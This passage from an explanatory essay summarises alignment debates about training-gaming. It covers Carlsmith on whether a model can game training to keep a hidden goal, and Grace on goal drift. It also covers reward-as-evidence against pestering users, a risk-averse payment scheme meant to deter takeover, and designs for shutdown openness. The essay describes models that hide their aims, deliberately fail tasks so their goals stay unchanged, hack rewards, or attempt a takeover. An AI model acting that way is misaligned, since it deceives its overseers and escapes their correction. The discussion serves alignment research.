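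Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so neatly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to strengthen whatever led to better stacking. Trying hard to stack well might not protect the altruism. The altruist could easily end up loving well-laid bricks and caring about little else. Likewise, an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades to earn money for the cause would probably become less tender towards animals. A companion program that produced cheerful reports only to protect its concern for users might also come to like the reports themselves.

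Katja Grace raised a further problem. If a model games its training because it wants to make paperclips later, a model that wanted staples would game it equally well. In symbols, if $R$ is the reward and $G$ is the content of the hidden goal, then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial G} = 0$$

as long as the goal still gives the model a reason to game its training. The reward doesn't push the goal anywhere, which looks like support for crystallisation, but it doesn't hold the goal in place either. Other influences, such as pressure towards simpler networks, could make it drift. And if the model expected to end up wanting staples, it would have less reason to play along in the first place.

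A looser version of the claim is more plausible. A model that wants paperclips might accept a future self that wants only blue ones, since blue paperclips are still paperclips. Carlsmith isn't sure whether this is enough, which depends on how far the model's goals move. He also considers a model that arranges to fail at its tasks if its goal changes, so that training would avoid changing the goal, but he thinks this would be very hard for any system that isn't vastly superhuman. Letting a system's values keep updating therefore doesn't guarantee that training will correct a system that hides its aims, though the system can't count on keeping those aims either.

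### Rewards for a system that keeps learning

In December 2025 Byrnes called for more research on reward functions that wouldn't produce ruthless agents, and offered human social instincts as an example to study. Somebody suggested searching for good reward functions by simulating many agents together. Byrnes agreed that trial and error could set the strength of different drives. But he said that a search succeeds only if some of the options are good, and that agents might learn to care about other AIs in the simulation rather than people.

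Another suggestion in that discussion was to treat reward as evidence about what matters instead of as the thing to maximise. Suppose a companion program estimates its user's happiness at 5 and gives its own estimate and the user's reports equal weight. If the user reports 9, the estimate rises to 7. But if the program pestered the user into saying 9, it gives the report no weight and the estimate stays at 5, so it gains nothing by pestering. The person who suggested this knew of no well-known algorithm that quite fits the idea. The program would need an accurate model of how reports relate to happiness, because if it wrongly counted the reports it had extracted as evidence, it would pester as before.

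A different proposal, which the philosopher William MacAskill has explained, leaves the reward alone and tries to make the system cautious. Developers pay the AI real resources during training and set the payments so that maximising reward also maximises the expected value of

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth and $\alpha$ is how strongly it dislikes risk. This quantity can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per dollar and no wealth to begin with, a certain $24 has a utility of about 0.91. A 90% chance of owning everything, with nothing otherwise, has a utility of at most 0.90. Such an AI would take the $24 rather than attempt a takeover at those odds, whatever it wanted the money for.

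A supporter says this makes reward hacking impossible, because every increase in expected reward also increases expected utility. But that utility depends on the AI's reward, not on how well the user's life goes. If the reward is based on users saying they are happy, the developers will reward the AI for pestering users to say so. The proposal also relies on training to produce an AI that values reward in the intended way, which Turner's argument about reward gives some reason to doubt. The proposal may reduce the danger of a takeover without bringing the AI any closer to making people happy.

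The same supporter recommended designs meant to keep an AI open to shutdown and monitoring. At least one of them works only if the AI maximises its reward, so over-sculpting would be the aim. Byrnes replied that such designs often describe a motivation in words or mathematics but skip the hard part, such as how a program identifies a person or a person's wishes within what it has learned. He also asked why someone who could write the right motivation as working code wouldn't give it directly to the planner and remove the reinforcement learning.
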